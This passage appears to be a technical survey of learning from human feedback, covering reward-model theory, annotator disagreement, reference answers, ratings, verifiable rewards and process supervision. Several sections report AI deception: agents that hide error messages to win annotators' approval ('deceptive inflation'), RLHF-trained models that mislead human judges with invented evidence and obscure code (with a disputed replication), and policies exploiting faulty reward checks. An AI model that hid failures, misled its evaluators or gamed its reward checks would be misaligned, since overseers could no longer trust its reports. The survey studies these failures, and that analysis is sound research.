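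*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) uses a more general model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the reward gap divided by a noise level. Comparisons determine only this ratio, so a fitted gap measures how consistently annotators choose, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is about 3. If only 55% prefer the answer with the correct drug dose, because few of them can check it, the gap is 0.2. Policy training would then give about 15 times as much weight to the spelling as to the dose.

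### How much one comparison reveals

Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between two answers and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the probability that the first one wins, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $z$ be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of the outcome's log-probability with respect to $\Delta$ is $z-p$, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. This variance, called the Fisher information, measures how much information one comparison provides about the gap. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about $100/(p(1-p))$ comparisons of the same two answers.

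| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 15,000 |

A comparison between two answers with a gap of 3 gives about a quarter as much information about the gap as a comparison with a gap of 1. When nearly everyone chooses the same answer, one more vote for it adds little, and the estimate of the gap depends mainly on how often people choose the other answer.

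Lopsided pairs are still the easiest to put in the right order. At a gap of 3, a single annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 270 annotators to be right that often. The best pairs to label therefore depend on whether developers want to know the order of the answers or the size of the gap.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared. The simplest reward model whose label complexity theorists can work out is $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features that a language model computes from the prompt and answer, and $\eta$ is a list of $d$ weights to learn. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two compared answers' features. Liu and colleagues give $d$ as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288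 for GPT-3.

With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of order $d/n$, and no method can improve on this rate in general. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error, and halving the typical error in a gap takes four times as many comparisons.

People may care about only a few features. Yao and colleagues give the example of a phone buyer who looks at the price, camera and design and ignores where the phone was made. If only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, they prove that the best possible rate falls to order

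$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

The logarithmic factor arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. With 20 relevant features out of 4,096, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 106, or roughly one-fortieth of 4,096, so the learner needs roughly one-fortieth as many comparisons, constants aside.

The constants are large, however. If reward gaps never exceed 1 and the noise level is 1, Yao and colleagues' values for the Bradley–Terry model give an upper bound on the squared error of about 140,000 divided by $n$, at 99% confidence. A reward model that gives all answers the same score already has a squared error of at most 1, so the guarantee is useful only beyond about 140,000 comparisons. The actual error may be much smaller, so the theorem is more useful for predicting how the number of labels needed grows than for estimating the number itself.

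The method that achieves this rate would also have to try all of the more than $10^{53}$ possible sets of 20 features. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this method comes close to the best rate if the features of the compared answers don't overlap too much. Without such a condition, their bound on the squared error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

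Language models break several of these assumptions. The theory treats the features as fixed and known, while developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features and that only a few of them matter. But a quality such as accuracy may not be represented by just a few of the 4,096 features. If the network spreads it over all of them, $k$ is close to $d$ and the advantage of sparsity disappears. Yao and colleagues report that their sparse methods did better than widely used ones on real alignment data, so the sparsity assumption may be useful even when it holds only roughly. Finally, the bound covers the pairs of answers that annotators compared, and a trained policy may write quite different answers.

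### Agreement between annotators

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that each prefers the first answer. They agree 61% of the time when the answers' scores differ by 1 and 91% of the time when they differ by 3, so frequent disagreement is normal when the scores are close.

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose 73% of choices favour answer A. Each annotator may be unsure and pick A 73% of the time, or 73% of annotators may always pick A and the rest always B. In both cases, two different annotators agree 61% of the time. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the cases, because an unsure annotator repeats the first choice 61% of the time and a committed one always does. Datasets with one choice per pair can't be used to make this distinction.

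Annotators can also agree and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with Python experience judge whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with the benchmark's full test results. If the students had made mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The much higher actual correlation suggests that they made many of the same mistakes, likely because they checked programs in similar ways, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A majority vote would preserve such mistakes. These figures come from yes-or-no verdicts by a small group, so agreement on choices between chatbot answers could be higher or lower.

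### One reward for people who want different things

A single reward model has to combine the preferences of everyone who labelled the data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 3 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4.

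*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem as one of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot is trained on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score those answers higher, although the minority who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

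Fitting the same data in a better way cannot fix this in general. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, A would have the higher average utility, but the annotators would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns only from such choices gets the order of average utilities wrong in some cases, even with unlimited data.

Random mistakes by annotators help a little here. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, those who mildly prefer A pick it 73% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B pick A only 5% of the time. When 60% of people mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, A wins about 46% of comparisons, so the fit correctly favours B. But with a 70–30 split, A wins 53% and the fit favours A, even though B is still better on average by 0.2. This happens because, beyond a certain point, a stronger preference barely changes how often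 someone picks an answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove which rule the fit follows when there are many answers. The Borda count of an answer is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can assign any score to any answer, the fitted rewards put the answers in order of their Borda counts. At the best fit, raising or lowering the reward of an answer $a$ can't improve the log-likelihood. Apart from a small term that keeps the rewards finite, this requires

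$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of other answers. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher fitted rewards, so the fitted rewards and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order.

Borda counts can overrule a majority. If 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though most annotators prefer A.

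| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats both rivals in direct comparisons, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although annotators chose A over B 60% of the time. A would get the highest reward if C were not in the dataset, so the outcome depends on which other answers annotators compared. Annotators may also benefit from dishonesty, since A would have the highest Borda count if the first group falsely claimed to prefer C to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats RLHF objectives as voting rules because each one settles disagreements in its own way, whether or not the developers intended it to.

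The fitted order does match average utility when hidden differences between people shift the utility of every answer independently and with the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't unusual. This assumption fits random taste much better than it fits the Pell Grant example, where one group has a special reason to care about one kind of answer.

### Reward models that allow for disagreement

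Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a probability distribution over each answer's utility. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. They then gave it jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model, and checked whether it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

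| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that an answer's utility has only a 1% chance of falling below. It penalises answers that some annotators might strongly dislike, such as helpful but harmful ones. The average score from the same model did worse than the standard method, so the gain came from caution. A related version of the method also detected the mixture in the data. The answers themselves explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in utility on the separate datasets, but only 0.53 on the combined one. The team tested only the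 reward models and did not train a policy with them. The impossibility result applies to this method too, so it can show where people disagree but not how much each side cares.

If developers record who gave each label, they can fit a separate reward for each group. This recovers the preferences on both sides of the 60–40 split, but the developers still have to decide how to weigh them. The fitted reward gaps between answers aren't enough to determine the weights, because they also depend on how consistently each group's members choose. Two groups with equally strong preferences could have fitted gaps of 2 and 1 only because the second group's choices were twice as noisy.

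Some researchers drop the reward and look for a policy whose answers win at least half of the comparisons against any other policy's answers. In the three-answer example, this policy always gives answer A. It follows the majority, so it also ignores how strongly the minority prefers B.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways in which the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can represent. Their choices may also depend on earlier parts of their interaction with the language model, or be less consistent than the formula implies. The paper keeps the simple reward model but adds a second, more flexible model that predicts annotators' choices. Developers have the language model that wrote the answers, so they can generate any number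 of new pairs and use the second model to predict the choices on them. The training loss is the usual loss on the labelled pairs, minus the loss the second model predicts for those pairs, plus the loss it predicts for the new ones. The last two terms correct for a labelled sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

On a dataset from Anthropic, the resulting policies' answers won between 53% and 98% of comparisons with answers from nine other methods. The method needs fewer labels because the correction reduces random error when the simple model is wrong. The two added terms cancel on average, so with unlimited labels the method would choose the same rewards as the standard fit and would still favour A in the 60–40 example.

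### Annotators who see only part of what happened

The theory so far assumes that annotators can see what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines RLHF when annotators can't. In one example, the annotator sees only the log from an AI agent that installs software and can suppress the error messages.

Suppose two agents each succeed half of the time, and success is worth 1 and failure −1, so the true average value of each is 0. One agent leaves errors visible, so its log is clean when it succeeds and shows an error when it fails. The other hides errors, so its log is always clean. An annotator who thinks that a clean log means success 80% of the time values a clean log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a log with an error at −1. On average, the annotator therefore values the agent that hides errors at 0.6 and the agent that shows them at (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2.

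Even with more suspicious annotators, the hiding agent scores higher than the open one as long as they think a clean log has some chance of meaning success, because a visible error always means failure. For example, if they believe that only half of clean logs mean success, the hiding agent gets 0 and the open agent gets −0.5.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A second failure, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up real value to make a better impression. For example, producing a detailed report might lower the true value of a successful installation from 1 to 0.8, but raise the value the annotator assigns it from 0.6, for a clean log, to 0.8. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF produces a policy with at least one of these failures. Collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of how the annotators value what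 they see.

Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what annotators believe. In the example, the comparisons imply that a clean log is worth 1.6 more than a visible error. If annotators believe a clean log means success 80% of the time, and a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, the gap between success and failure must be 1.6/0.8 = 2, the correct value. As with noisy labels, the correction requires an accurate description of how the labels arise. Annotators' beliefs about long and unfamiliar tasks are probably much harder to describe than a flip rate.

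### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known correct results. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

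They trained models with about 7 billion parameters and tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because their annotators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

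Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model each answer came from. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more money for correct judgements. The table's approval column gives the change in percentage points. The last column shows how often people accepted a wrong answer to questions that both models got wrong.

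| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Readers did worse than chance once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward. The annotators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they didn't appear to be making less effort. Most of them got worse individually, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

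After RLHF, the reading model's invented evidence was more persuasive and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs written after RLHF were harder to read and often passed all of an annotator's tests. In one case, a program from before RLHF failed the annotator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. A program from after RLHF passed all of the annotator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

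### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the code cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they repeated the original training, Chandna and colleagues found that the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

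They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model, letting it reason in writing before answering, and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text fully caused the original effect in simulation. Their control experiment doesn't support a claim this strong. When they brought back the problems with missing text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages clearly explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or the written reasoning must have helped remove the original pattern.

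In a reply published with a longer version of the critique, Wen's team defended the design, arguing that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument has some merit, since many annotators judge claims they can't verify. But shortening the policy's own input is different, because it leaves the model with little to learn except how to argue.

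The replication covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. These criticisms apply less to the programming result, because its reward came from running real tests, although the software also cut about a third of the programming prompts. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. The criticisms don't change the finding that real people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. That finding is evidence that RLHF can produce misleading answers when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to be right, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and say it has already appeared in production systems when developers trained on users' feedback.

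### Whether human labels set an error floor

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) makes the much more general argument that if human labels lose information about the truth, a model that learns about its task only from those labels can never get its error below some positive floor, however many labels it has.

His main theorem has a valid proof but doesn't establish this, because the lower bound on error is already one of its assumptions. It assumes that every rule that fits the human labels best has a true error at least $\gamma$ above the minimum, with $\gamma>0$, and concludes that a learner that ends up with such a rule has an excess error of at least $\gamma$.

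Labels can lose information without causing excess error that more labels can't remove. Random flips at a single rate below one half destroy information but leave the best rule unchanged, so the error still shrinks towards the minimum as labels accumulate. Bias doesn't always cause such an error either. If two answers have true utilities of 2 and 1, and annotators overrate the second by 0.5, they still prefer the first. This example contradicts another of the paper's theorems, that any bias which varies between policies must make the chosen policy worse.

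The experiments don't demonstrate a floor either. On human preference data, the reward models trained only on human labels picked the preferred answer between 35% and 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 72.6% on the helpfulness part of similar data, so these low scores probably reflect a fault in the setup. The largest model's accuracy also kept rising, from 34.9% with 2,000 comparisons to 45.7% with 16,000. Adding scores from another language model is supposed to raise performance above the floor, but it made the results slightly worse in 4 of the 12 cases across dataset sizes. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% when a check against the answer key replaced the human-trained score, but such a check guarantees a perfect score.

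A narrower version of the claim is correct. If two different truths lead annotators to give every label with the same probability, no amount of labelling can distinguish them. Rodriguez Dominguez proves this too, and the separation condition of Wang, Ning and Roth fails in this case. Suppose half of an agent's installations succeed and it hides all its errors. Annotators then see the same clean log after a success and a failure, and a learner that relies on their judgements will get half of the installations wrong. Running the installed software would show which ones worked.

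## Reference answers, ratings and pass-or-fail checks

Besides comparisons of two answers, developers train on labels for a single answer, such as a reference answer for the model to imitate, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or the result of an automatic check. Ratings and checks are bandit feedback, meaning they evaluate only the answer the model wrote.

### One acceptable answer among many

Most prompts have many good answers, but a fine-tuning example usually contains just one. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can do with such examples. In each round, the learner answers a question and then sees one acceptable answer, but it is never told whether its own answer was acceptable.

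Their simplest example has two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". Seeing a 0 would refute "always 1" if each question had a single right answer, but here both answers may be acceptable. The learner therefore has to keep track of sets of rules instead of single rules. The acceptable answers might be only 0, only 1, or both, and seeing a 0 eliminates only the second case. If the learner answers 0 from then on, it will be right in both remaining cases, so it makes at most one mistake without needing to know whether 1 was also acceptable.

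Theorists often measure how hard a class of rules is to learn with a dimension, a number computed from the class. Shao, Fang and colleagues define one for this setting using a tree of all the ways a game of $T$ rounds could go. Each node is a question, and each branch is an answer the learner might give, together with the acceptable answer an opponent would reveal in response. The dimension is the largest number $q$ for which there is a tree where, for every path, some collection of rules fits all the revealed answers and makes at least $q$ of the learner's answers wrong. They prove that $q$ equals the number of mistakes that the best learner that doesn't randomise makes in the worst case. A class is learnable by such a learner when this number grows more slowly than $T$.

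With $n$ rules and two possible answers, the learner makes at most $n$ mistakes. Infinite classes of rules can be much harder. For example, suppose each rule is a sine wave shifted sideways by some amount. If every question had one right answer, a single example would leave at most two candidate waves. But when other acceptable answers stay hidden, an opponent can make any learner that doesn't randomise err in at least half of the rounds.

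All of this assumes set realizability, which means that one fixed collection of rules generates exactly the acceptable answers to every question. For "always 0" and "always 1", the acceptable answers must then be the same in every round. If we require only that one of the rules is always acceptable, and let the other answer be acceptable in some rounds but not others, these two rules are enough to defeat any learner, even one that randomises. In each round, the opponent reveals whichever answer the learner thought less likely. The learner favoured one answer, say 0, in at least half of the $T$ rounds, and in those rounds the opponent revealed 1. The opponent can then declare that 1 was acceptable in every round, and 0 only in the rounds where it revealed 0. The learner was wrong with probability at least one half in at least $T/2$ rounds, so it makes at least $T/4$ mistakes on average, while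 "always 1" makes none.

The result is pessimistic because real prompts don't adapt to the learner in this way. But the difficulty behind it is realistic, because some questions allow several answers and a reference answer doesn't show whether its question is one of them.

### Reference answers compared with other labels

In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) assume that questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution rather than chosen by an opponent. Each question has at most $\ell$ acceptable answers. They compare reference answers with the full set of acceptable answers and with a pass-or-fail verdict on an answer the learner proposes.

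In one of their examples, every question has three possible answers. Under most of the candidate rules, answer 1 is always acceptable, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always acceptable and 1 never is. The learner can tell whether the exceptional rule is true from the full set of acceptable answers to one question, or from one verdict on answer 1. It will then never be wrong if it always answers 2 when the exceptional rule is true and always answers 1 otherwise.

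Reference answers may never show which kind of rule is true. If their writer avoids answer 1, the learner sees a mixture of 2s and 3s, which fits both kinds. On a new question, answering 1 is wrong if the exceptional rule is true. If that rule is false, and the choice between 2 and 3 follows no pattern, answering 2 or 3 is wrong half the time. The best compromise is to answer 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one third in either case, however many reference answers the learner has seen.

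Hanneke and colleagues prove that reference answers suffice exactly when full sets would be enough to learn the overlaps of up to $\ell+1$ rules. An overlap is the set of answers that all of the rules accept. The learner can't use a reference answer to distinguish between rules that accept it, so it needs answers in their overlap. In the example, the exceptional rule and an ordinary one overlap in a single answer, 2 or 3, which changes unpredictably from question to question.

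Even when reference answers suffice, the learner may need many more of them than full sets. For the worst classes, the number of reference answers grows as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while the number of full sets grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. With three acceptable answers per question, reducing the error from 10% to 1% could take about 1,000 times as many reference answers but only about ten times as many full sets. Some classes of the same dimension don't require these extra reference answers. The theory also requires a fixed limit on the number of acceptable answers, which is unrealistic for something like an essay. Hanneke and colleagues show that without such a limit, no dimension that depends only on a class's finite parts can distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

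### Why imitation can pick the wrong rule

Learning is more likely to succeed when there are finitely many candidates and each one specifies every acceptable answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, make this assumption and show that the usual way of fine-tuning, maximising the likelihood of the reference answers, can fail to find a good policy even when the reference answers are perfect.

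Suppose each question has 11 acceptable answers under the true rule and 10 under a false one, and the reference answer is always the only answer the two lists share. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the acceptable answers gives the reference answer a probability of 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the false rule. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule, and the learned policy is right only a tenth of the time. More examples only strengthen the preference for the false rule. If the policy can instead assign any probabilities to a rule's acceptable answers, it will copy the reference answers to questions it has seen, but on new questions it may follow any rule consistent with those answers.

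Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that avoids this. It starts with a weight of 1 on each candidate rule and gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the most total weight. When it sees the reference answer, it drops every candidate that rejects that answer. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer, although it doesn't know whether its own answer was wrong.

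With $N$ candidates, this learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. At each mistake, its own answer had at least as much weight behind it as the reference answer, so dropping candidates removes at least as much weight as doubling adds, and the total never rises above $N$. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles at each mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $N$. For example, 20 yes-or-no settings give about a million candidates, and the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the surviving candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to $N$.

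For questions drawn at random, the number of reference answers needed is of order $(\ln N+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, the same form as for perfect labels, no matter how many answers are acceptable. This is consistent with the much faster growth that Hanneke and colleagues found, because their hard classes are infinite. It is also consistent with the failure of two rules in the online game, where the candidates didn't determine which answers were acceptable. However, the learner keeps a separate weight for each candidate, so it can't be run directly on all the possible parameter settings of a neural network. This bound shows that reference answers can contain enough information, even if fine-tuning doesn't always extract it.

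### Recognising errors from correct examples

A learner may know enough to write acceptable answers but not enough to recognise bad ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must decide whether a language model ever hallucinates, or produces false statements. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and each true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if its verdict is correct from some finite time onward.

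Suppose all possible statements are numbered. The even-numbered ones are all true, and the odd-numbered ones are either all true or true only up to some unknown limit. A model can keep writing new true statements forever by using only even numbers. But suppose a detector must judge a model that produces every statement. If all the statements are true, the detector must eventually declare the model free of errors. By then it has seen only finitely many odd-numbered statements, so there could still be a limit just after the last one. If it withdraws its verdict after a long wait without new odd numbers, an opponent can start showing new ones again, and repeat this forever.

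Providing false statements labelled as false removes the problem, because the detector can declare the model free of errors until it sees an odd-numbered statement labelled "false", and then change its verdict once.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the whole set of true statements. Earlier work had shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. Adding labelled false statements makes detection possible for any countable collection. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that a learner can always generate new true statements from true statements alone, provided that each candidate set is infinite. Detection is possible for sets of multiples, such as all multiples of 2 or all multiples of 3, because the smallest number that ever appears identifies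 the set. Karbasi and colleagues nevertheless use these sets to illustrate the difficulty of detection.

The paper presents the theorem as support for RLHF. The theorem better supports the use of explicit labels marking statements as false, because the preferred answer in a comparison may be false and the rejected one true. It also does not establish how many negative labels a detector needs.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

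Ratings can provide negative labels without anyone comparing two answers, and users of a deployed product can rate answers as they go. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy directly on such ratings. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

Let $u$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives an answer and the probability that the starting model gave it. Let $z$ be the average of $u$ over the policy's own answers, which serves as the reference point. With $\sigma$ the logistic function as before, the loss for one rated answer is

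$$\lambda_{+}\big(1-\sigma(\beta(u-z))\big)\ \text{for a thumbs-up},\qquad \lambda_{-}\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z-u))\big)\ \text{for a thumbs-down}.$$

A thumbs-up pushes $u$ above the reference point, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off, and developers can use $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ to give more weight to the rarer rating.

The closest method to KTO for comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(u_w-u_l))$, where $u_w$ belongs to the preferred answer and $u_l$ to the rejected one. KTO uses an average in place of the second answer. When the policy has moved strongly against a label, so that the number inside $\sigma$ is −4, the slope of the loss is about 0.98 for DPO but only 0.018 for KTO with $\lambda=1$. A thumbs-up on an answer the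 policy has come to avoid therefore has little effect under KTO, which limits the harm from careless labels but also makes it harder to correct the policy when the answer is good.

Two thumbs-ups from a user suggest that both answers met that user's standard, which a comparison doesn't show. But standards differ between people, a difference that mostly cancels out when one person compares two answers. Training on a strict user's thumbs-down also lowers the probability of an answer without indicating which answer should replace it.

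The standard users apply affects how much their ratings reveal about the difference between two answers. Suppose users approve one answer 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. It takes about 200 ratings, half for each answer, for the difference in approval rates to be twice its standard error. If the approval rates were 60% and 40%, about 96 ratings would be enough, although the odds of approval differ by a factor of 2.25 in both cases. If the same hidden scores also determined comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer would win 69% of the time, and about 23 comparisons would be enough. Ratings are easier to collect than comparisons, but developers may need far more of them to rank good answers.

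### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies to tasks whose answers a program can check. A policy attempts a problem, and the program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The policy isn't given the reference answer, so it has to generate its own solution.

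Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and training scores each attempt relative to the others. If attempt $i$ receives the reward $R_i$, its score is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for those with negative scores. If one attempt out of eight passes, it scores 2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. All tokens in an attempt get the same score, so a successful attempt also reinforces any wrong turns it contained.

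When all attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Making groups larger helps only slowly. At a success rate of 1%, all 64 attempts in a group still fail 53% of the time. The K2 team dropped problems that the starting model nearly always solved, which avoids waste at the high-success end of the table.

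Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check passes correct answers with probability $a$ and incorrect ones with probability $b$, independently of anything else about them. On average, correct answers then receive $a-b$ more reward than incorrect ones. Random errors weaken the signal but leave its direction unchanged as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the policy may learn to produce the wrong answers that pass, such as false sentences that contain "Ramaphosa". It can learn this only if it sometimes writes such an answer by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in these rewards, cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a faulty reward even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

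### The price of bandit feedback

A pass-or-fail verdict usually gives less information than a full label. Suppose a classifier has to choose among $K$ classes, and the only feedback is whether its choice was right. If it guesses at random while collecting data, each guess has a $1/K$ chance of passing, and each pass reveals the full label. Collecting $n$ full labels therefore takes about $Kn$ checks. With ten classes, collecting the 370 labels in the earlier example would take about 3,700 checks.

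A learner that also uses its failed guesses may need fewer, because each one rules out a class. Hanneke and colleagues' bound for pass-or-fail feedback contains the same extra factor $K$. They don't prove that the factor is necessary in general, but it is for some simple hypothesis classes. For example, if all questions have the same unknown answer, one full label reveals it, while a learner that gets only pass-or-fail verdicts may have to rule out $K-1$ answers one at a time.

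Language models have far more than ten possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so random guessing would almost never succeed. RLVR works because pre-training has already concentrated the policy's probability on plausible answers. The number of attempts needed then depends on the policy's success rate rather than the number of possible answers. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts per pass. If the success rate is practically zero, more checks won't help unless developers also change which answers the policy tries.

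### Scoring the outcome or each step

In outcome supervision, a check on the final result gives one label to an attempt that may contain thousands of tokens. In process supervision, an annotator judges every step. Step labels cost more, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that they aren't always much better, even though they seem much more informative. The proof relies on three main assumptions about attempts of $H$ steps.

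Assumption 1: The score of an attempt is the sum of the true scores of its steps.

Assumption 2: The true scoring rule belongs to a known class of $N$ candidate rules.

Assumption 3 is that the labelled attempts have good coverage of what the trained policy will do. At each step, no combination of situation and action is more than $C$ times as common under the trained policy as in the labelled attempts.

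A learner can then fit step scores so that their sums match the $n$ outcome labels as closely as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated average score of a new policy is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

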